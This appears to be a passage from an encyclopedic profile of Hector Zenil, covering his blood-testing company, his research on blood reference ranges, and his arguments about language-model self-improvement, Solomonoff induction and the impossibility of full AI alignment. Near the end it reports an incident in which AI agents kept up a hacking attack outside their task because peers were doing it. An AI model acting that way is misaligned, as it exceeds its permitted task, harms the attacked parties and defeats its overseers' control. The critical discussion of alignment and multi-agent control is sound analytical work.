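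The company also announced in 2022 that it had received certification under ISO 13485, an international standard for how a manufacturer organises design, testing and production. The certificate covers the company's procedures, not the accuracy of its device.

Accuracy is the main gap in the public evidence. Oxford Immune Algorithmics claims "accuracy equivalent to clinical laboratory equipment" for its line of devices. To show this, researchers would test the same patients' blood on PROXIMA and a hospital analyser and report how far the results differ, especially at the very low counts that matter in chemotherapy. Finger-prick samples need particular care because counts can vary from one drop to the next. The launch reports contain no figures from such a comparison, and no title on Zenil's publication list describes one. The reports mention early pilots in Britain, Canada and the United Arab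 Emirates and positive first comments from NHS laboratory staff, but do not give the number of participants. LabMedica reports that further testing is under way.

The company calls PROXIMA the first full blood count analyser designed and made in Britain. This is doubtful because Entia, a London company, has a home blood-count system called Liberty. Newcastle Hospitals compared Liberty with laboratory analysers in several studies, and it has the UKCA mark and approval for chemotherapy patients to use at home. PROXIMA could still be first in a narrower sense if Liberty measures fewer things or is made abroad.

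Some of the marketing is much less careful. In *AGI to solve disease*, Oxford Immune Algorithmics presents its software as artificial general intelligence and mentions a collection of 250,000 labelled images of single cells. On its page about the device, the company says the collection has over 250 million cells, a thousand times as many. In *The Science of Causal Health*, it says its founder created "superintelligent AI" and that Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Solomonoff "solved" superintelligence at a Dartmouth College workshop in the late 1950s. The workshop took place in 1956, when Chaitin was a child, and the theory the three later developed rests on uncomputable quantities. LabMedica describes the networks in PROXIMA as convolutional networks and vision transformers, both standard tools for analysing images.

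### King's College London and other roles

Zenil is now a senior lecturer (a grade King's also calls associate professor) in the School of Biomedical Engineering and Imaging Sciences at King's. King's gives no start date. The biography on his website did not mention the post in May 2024, though it may have been out of date. He helps lead a course that teaches master's-level students in fields such as medical AI and robotics the skills needed to turn healthcare technology into products. Zenil lists two doctoral students at King's, and 12 master's and three undergraduate students he has supervised or co-supervised there.

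He is also a research associate member of a cancer group at the Francis Crick Institute in London, and was a trustee of the ageing-research society from 2023 to 2026. He reports serving as a director or adviser for healthcare companies in Britain, Canada, France and the United Arab Emirates. Endole links him to one other British company, Algovet Ltd. He founded the Arrival Institute, which reflects his interest in recognising and decoding messages from extraterrestrial life.

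Zenil's recent biomedical papers are mostly about blood. He co-wrote a 2026 paper in *Computers in Biology and Medicine* with Kourosh Saeb-Parsy and others on combining routine blood markers into indexes of health and biological age. Saeb-Parsy, a transplant surgeon at Cambridge, is Algocyte's chief medical officer and leads its UK Biobank project, which began in March 2022 to train and test the company's AI on health records and blood tests. Three more papers from 2026 had King's students as first authors: a review of portable blood-testing devices, a study of how diseases cluster by their traces in blood, and an analysis of the "normal" ranges that laboratories use. A fifth paper, on childhood brain tumours, has been accepted by *Applied Network Science*.

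The paper on normal ranges is closest to the company's purpose. In *Similarity analysis of blood count reference intervals reveals no ethnic or geographic structure* (2026), published in *npj Digital Public Health*, Wu, Zenil and colleagues argue for comparing blood results with a person's own usual values. Laboratories usually compare them with the range that covers 95% of healthy people, which for haemoglobin in men is roughly 130 to 170 grams per litre. A man whose level is normally 165 could therefore fall to 135, losing almost a fifth of his haemoglobin, and still receive a normal result. Comparing that result with his usual level would reveal the drop.

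A single marker can still differ between ethnic groups even if there is no overall ethnic pattern. Many people of African or Middle Eastern descent carry a harmless gene variant that lowers their count of neutrophils, the most common white blood cells, and doctors can use lower thresholds for them when monitoring clozapine treatment. This strengthens the case for personal values, because a patient's own earlier results would account for the variant without doctors having to classify the patient by ethnicity.

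However, frequent testing can produce many false alarms. If software flagged any marker outside the range that covers 95% of a healthy person's own readings, and 12 markers varied independently, each test would have about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^12). The real rate would be lower because blood markers tend to move together. Flagging only more extreme readings would reduce it further but would also miss some early signs of disease. Whether Algocyte's approach helps patients depends on the balance between false alarms and missed disease, which only a trial that follows people over time could measure. The company plans to add the software that tracks each person's baseline in a future release.

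## His arguments about large language models, self-improvement and alignment

Since 2025 Zenil has applied his distinction between statistics and short programs to large language models. In a paper that he posted in January 2026 and later revised heavily, he argues that these models compress text statistically and do not search for the programs that could have produced it. He also argues that a model trained only on its own output cannot become superintelligent.

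### Why imitation alone does not improve a model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy. If P is the distribution of the training text and Q is the model's, then

cross-entropy = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the text, which the model cannot change. D(P‖Q) is the number of extra bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions instead of the true probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P.

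If a model writes all the training text for its successor, the training distribution P is the old model's own distribution, and the successor with the lowest possible error is an exact copy of the old model. Perfect learning would therefore produce the same model in every generation, however much computing power was available.

Real learners do worse because they learn from a finite sample, and rare items missing from it can disappear for good. One measure of diversity is the chance that two randomly drawn items differ. If each round replaces the old distribution with a sample of N items, this chance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N. With samples of 1,000, about 37% of the diversity is left after 1,000 rounds.

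Improvement needs a criterion from outside the loop, and the simplest one is fresh data. Suppose a share αₜ of the training text in round t comes from the real distribution P, and the current model Qₜ writes the rest. For a perfect learner,

Qₜ₊₁ − P = (1 − αₜ)(Qₜ − P)

so each round multiplies the error by 1 − αₜ. In January, Zenil argued that a model must drift away from reality if the share of outside data falls towards zero. His revision contains a counterexample. Let the share be 1/(t + 2), so that it starts at a half and then falls to a third, a quarter and so on. The error is multiplied by 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and after t rounds the product is 1/(t + 1). After 99 rounds, outside data make up about 1% of the training text, but only 1% of the initial error remains.

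The initial error shrinks toward zero only if the sum of the shares grows without limit, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does. If the shares fell faster, as in 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, …, half of the initial error would remain. The example also ignores new errors. If every round added a random error of the same typical size, these errors would still build up, so the January argument about drift still partly holds unless the samples also grow.

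### Testing models against Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction considers every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, and gives short programs more weight:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

The probability that the symbol *a* follows the sequence *x* is M(xa)/M(x). For example, the program "print the even numbers" is short and produces 2, 4, 6, 8, so 10 is a likely next number. No computer can calculate M exactly.

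Its main attraction is a guarantee that comes from mixing predictors. If a mixture gives a predictor a weight of w, the mixture's probability for any data is at least w times that predictor's. Its total shortfall against that predictor is therefore at most −log₂ w bits, however much data there is. M includes every computable predictor, so it has such a guarantee against each of them.

Zenil objects that cross-entropy rewards a good fit to the training text and contains no weighting by program length. A network might learn something similar, but the training objective does not require it to.

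The revised paper tests this on 26 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. The models predicted the next digit in sequences from a declared class of programs. They were compared with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a simple statistical method that predicts symbols from how often they have already occurred. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 needs at most −log₂ 0.10 = 3.32 bits more than the code alone to encode a sequence.

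| | Shortfall after 24 symbols (bits) |
|---|---|
| Allowed by the guarantee | 3.32 |
| Best model | 4.5 |
| Median model | 36.5 |
| Worst model | 128 |

The best model fell short by 4.5 bits, which means it gave the digits about 23 times less probability than the simple code did. The guarantee allows ten times less. Three checkpoints seemed to level off at two to four times the allowance, but the others showed no sign of levelling off before the sequences ended.

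The result applies only to models predicting digits directly, without first reasoning or writing a program. Putting a space after each digit sharply changed some of the other measurements, so part of the outcome depends on formatting. Two model families showed opposite trends as size increased, and Zenil draws no conclusion about whether larger models come closer to Solomonoff's method.

### The case that language models approximate it

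Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that training does move a model towards M. They use a trained model to compress a text, then treat the compressed text, together with instructions for unpacking it, as a program that prints the text. The total weight of all such programs can't exceed M, because M includes the weight of every program that prints the text. A model with a lower training error compresses better, which raises this total towards M.

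This is a valid way to get a lower limit on M, but it does not show that the model predicts as M would. A prediction is a ratio of two values of M, and lower limits on both values do not determine their ratio. Wan and Mei also build the model's billions of parameters into the reference machine, so they add nothing to the program's length. The invariance theorem allows this, but the resulting constant is enormous, a difficulty Vitányi also raised about Zenil's values for short strings. In his revision, Zenil accepts the construction but attributes the weighting by program length to the construction rather than the training.

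Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesise more tentatively, in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, that transformers, the networks behind language models, approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing predictor. Transformers can in principle carry out any computation. Large untrained networks also seem to contain smaller ones already suited to particular tasks, and training could strengthen these much as Solomonoff induction favours programs that fit the data. But Young and Witbrock also cite evidence that transformers generalise less well on tasks that need more powerful kinds of computation, and suggest that a mixture of simpler machines may describe transformers better.

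The most direct challenge to Zenil comes from *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), in which Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on the output of programs run on universal Turing machines. This could work because the model that minimizes cross-entropy reproduces the distribution its training data came from. If the data come from a mixture weighted by program length, the best model is that mixture. Cross-entropy can therefore lead to a bounded form of Solomonoff induction when the data supply the weighting. In practice, the transformers often did best on sequences no longer than those in training, but often worst on longer ones. Young and Witbrock suggest that the way these networks encoded position may partly explain the poor results on longer sequences.

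A model can also be close to the ideal on average and still fail a test like Zenil's. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors whose average error across environments is within about η bits of the ideal mixture's. In an environment to which the mixture gives weight w, the extra error can be as large as about η/w. For example, if an opening sequence has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, a predictor could guess at random for the next million symbols after it, and its average loss would rise by at most one bit. Anyone who tested the predictor on that sequence would conclude that it was useless.

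Zenil's test shows that these 26 checkpoints, used as direct predictors of digits, lack the guarantee of his reference mixture. This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary training already produces Solomonoff induction. The test does not measure how closely the models approximate it on typical text, or what a network could learn from other data. No program can have the full guarantee, because for any computable predictor, another program can generate a sequence that always continues with a symbol to which the predictor assigns a low probability. This limit also applies to predictors built on Zenil's Coding Theorem Method (CTM).

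### How the argument changed during 2026

The January version called the idea that AI could improve itself indefinitely from its own outputs "mathematically unsound". It argued that using a verifier to check the outputs would not make this possible in open-ended fields such as language and physical reality, because no perfect verifier exists there. It also argued that searching for programs could escape the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about their source.

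The revision corrects statements that it calls too strong. It accepts that the inequality applies to every method, including Zenil's own, and that a program search can only extract what is already in the data and the method's assumptions. It also accepts proof checkers, tests of running code, the rules of a game and laboratory measurements as outside criteria. In the revision, a system that designs and runs its own experiments does not count as a closed loop, even if no human takes part.

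Zenil now says that language models need symbolic model synthesis to advance further. In this method, a system builds an explicit model, such as a program or an equation, works out what follows from it, tests the results independently and keeps what passes. He defines the method by what the system does, so a neural network that learned to do all of this would qualify. He says the newest frontier systems, including Fable and Astra, are no longer purely statistical because their developers have added such methods.

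The new position is much easier to defend, but it rules out less. If a system improves, Zenil can usually say that it has acquired the missing ingredient. He names one result that would count against him: a system that only imitates distributions, with no independent testing, yet keeps making confirmed discoveries in changing fields. Developers have little reason to build such a system, because outside tests are so useful.

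AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, improved by learning from its own output, with a proof checker as the outside criterion. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. During training it attempted a very large number of problems and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. In 2024 it solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof's improvement is consistent with the theorem about pure imitation, but it shows how little that theorem restricts systems that can test their work.

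Zenil's experiments support outside testing more than they support his preference for short programs. In one experiment, 48 hidden rules generated binary sequences, and several methods had to predict the next 64 digits of each sequence from its first 16.

| Method | Digits predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Small transformer | 54% |
| All rules that fit, weighted equally | 75% |
| Rules weighted towards short programs | 65% |
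| Rules weighted by the Block Decomposition Method (BDM) | 64% |

Giving every rule the same weight worked better on average than favouring short programs, the central idea of Solomonoff induction. The comparison with the transformer is also uneven because the other methods searched a list of candidate rules that included the right one.

In a second experiment, a program search that learned from its own predictions stayed at 54% after 14 rounds. It reached 99% when it instead received one true digit per round, and 100% when it could choose the most informative digit. All three versions were fully consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so consistency did not show which ones were improving.

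SuperARC, an earlier test that Zenil and three colleagues introduced in 2025, requires systems to find a compact model of a sequence and use it to predict what follows. The group reported that the language models of the time did worse on short binary sequences than a hybrid method based on CTM and BDM. CTM's tables cover short binary strings, so the hybrid had a considerable advantage. *Nature Communications* published the test in 2026, but its 2025 results provide little evidence about current models.

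### Is full alignment impossible?

Alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human values. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues, 2025) argues that full alignment is mathematically impossible. The paper assumes that a generally intelligent system must be computationally universal, so that Turing's result about halting applies to it. It also relies on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. It concludes that nobody can fully predict or control a general AI, and that any control system added to it would have the same limits.

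The conclusion goes further than the theorems. Turing's result rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program. In his own work in Lille, for example, Zenil determined which of the four-state machines halt.

Engineers can also design a system so that a guarantee is easy to prove. Suppose a heater runs arbitrary software, but a separate switch cuts the power at 60 degrees. Engineers can show that the switch will work without predicting what the software will do. Gödel's theorem doesn't help the impossibility argument here, since it establishes that some statements are unprovable, not that the claim about the switch is. However, a temperature limit is far simpler than "acts in accordance with human values", so such examples do not show that full alignment is possible.

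Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion but uses the mathematics more carefully. He notes that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify, though they do make a general method of certification unlikely. The obstacle is often the amount of computation needed, since verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. He also argues that human values conflict, change over time and may shift under the influence of AI itself. This is a better reason to doubt full alignment than undecidability, because it would apply even if people could predict a system's behaviour perfectly.

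### Relying on competing agents

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard misalignment as inevitable, so they propose to make use of it. They want many AI agents with different goals, which they call "neurodivergent" agents, so that people can side with the most helpful ones and no single agent dominates. They argue that if the agents are independent, the probability of all of them becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows.

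If each of five independent agents had a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance of all five becoming harmful would be 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. But if there were a 1% chance of a shared flaw that made every agent harmful, the joint risk would be at least 1%, however many agents there were. The calculation also leaves out the damage that one agent could do alone. The chance that at least one of the five independent agents becomes harmful is 41%, and it rises with every agent added. The proposal therefore depends on the other agents being able and willing to stop a harmful one.

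Language models may not err independently, because they learn from much of the same text and developers use similar methods to train them. In Zenil's 2026 tests, models' departures from the ideal mixture had a correlation of 0.29 across families and 0.47 within them. He treats the comparison as exploratory, but warns that a model may be a poor independent judge of another because they share errors.

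Agents can also lead each other to misbehave. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an AI evaluation group, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. Agents continued an attack after noting that it was outside their task, and one explained, "peers doing it. We should continue". He also argues that agents that are each well aligned can still be harmful as a group.

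In the alignment paper's experiment, chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, debated ethical questions in which human interests could conflict with those of the environment. A person or another AI agent then tried to change the chatbots' positions, and the researchers measured how far they moved. The open models expressed more varied opinions than the proprietary ones, probably because safeguards narrowed the proprietary models' range. Human and AI persuaders had different effects.

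These results are relevant to how easily one agent can influence another, but provide little support for the main proposal. The chatbots expressed opinions and had no real power or resources, so the debates could not show whether a varied group would restrain a dangerous member. If agents can change each other's minds, it is also less reasonable to assume that they fail independently.

### Superintelligence and his own methods

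In talks in 2025, Zenil said he expected superintelligence to help cure disease, but doubted that language models alone would lead to it. He uses the word more broadly than most people do. The alignment paper says that forms of superintelligence already exist, and gives the example of calculators, which are much better than people at arithmetic.

Zenil has a scientific and commercial interest in the alternative he proposes. He helped develop CTM, BDM and Algorithmic Information Dynamics, which are among the methods he proposes for model synthesis, and both papers list his company, Oxford Immune Algorithmics, as an affiliation. The revised 2026 paper acknowledges that these methods can favour a wrong explanation because it is short, and that other systems might do the same job.
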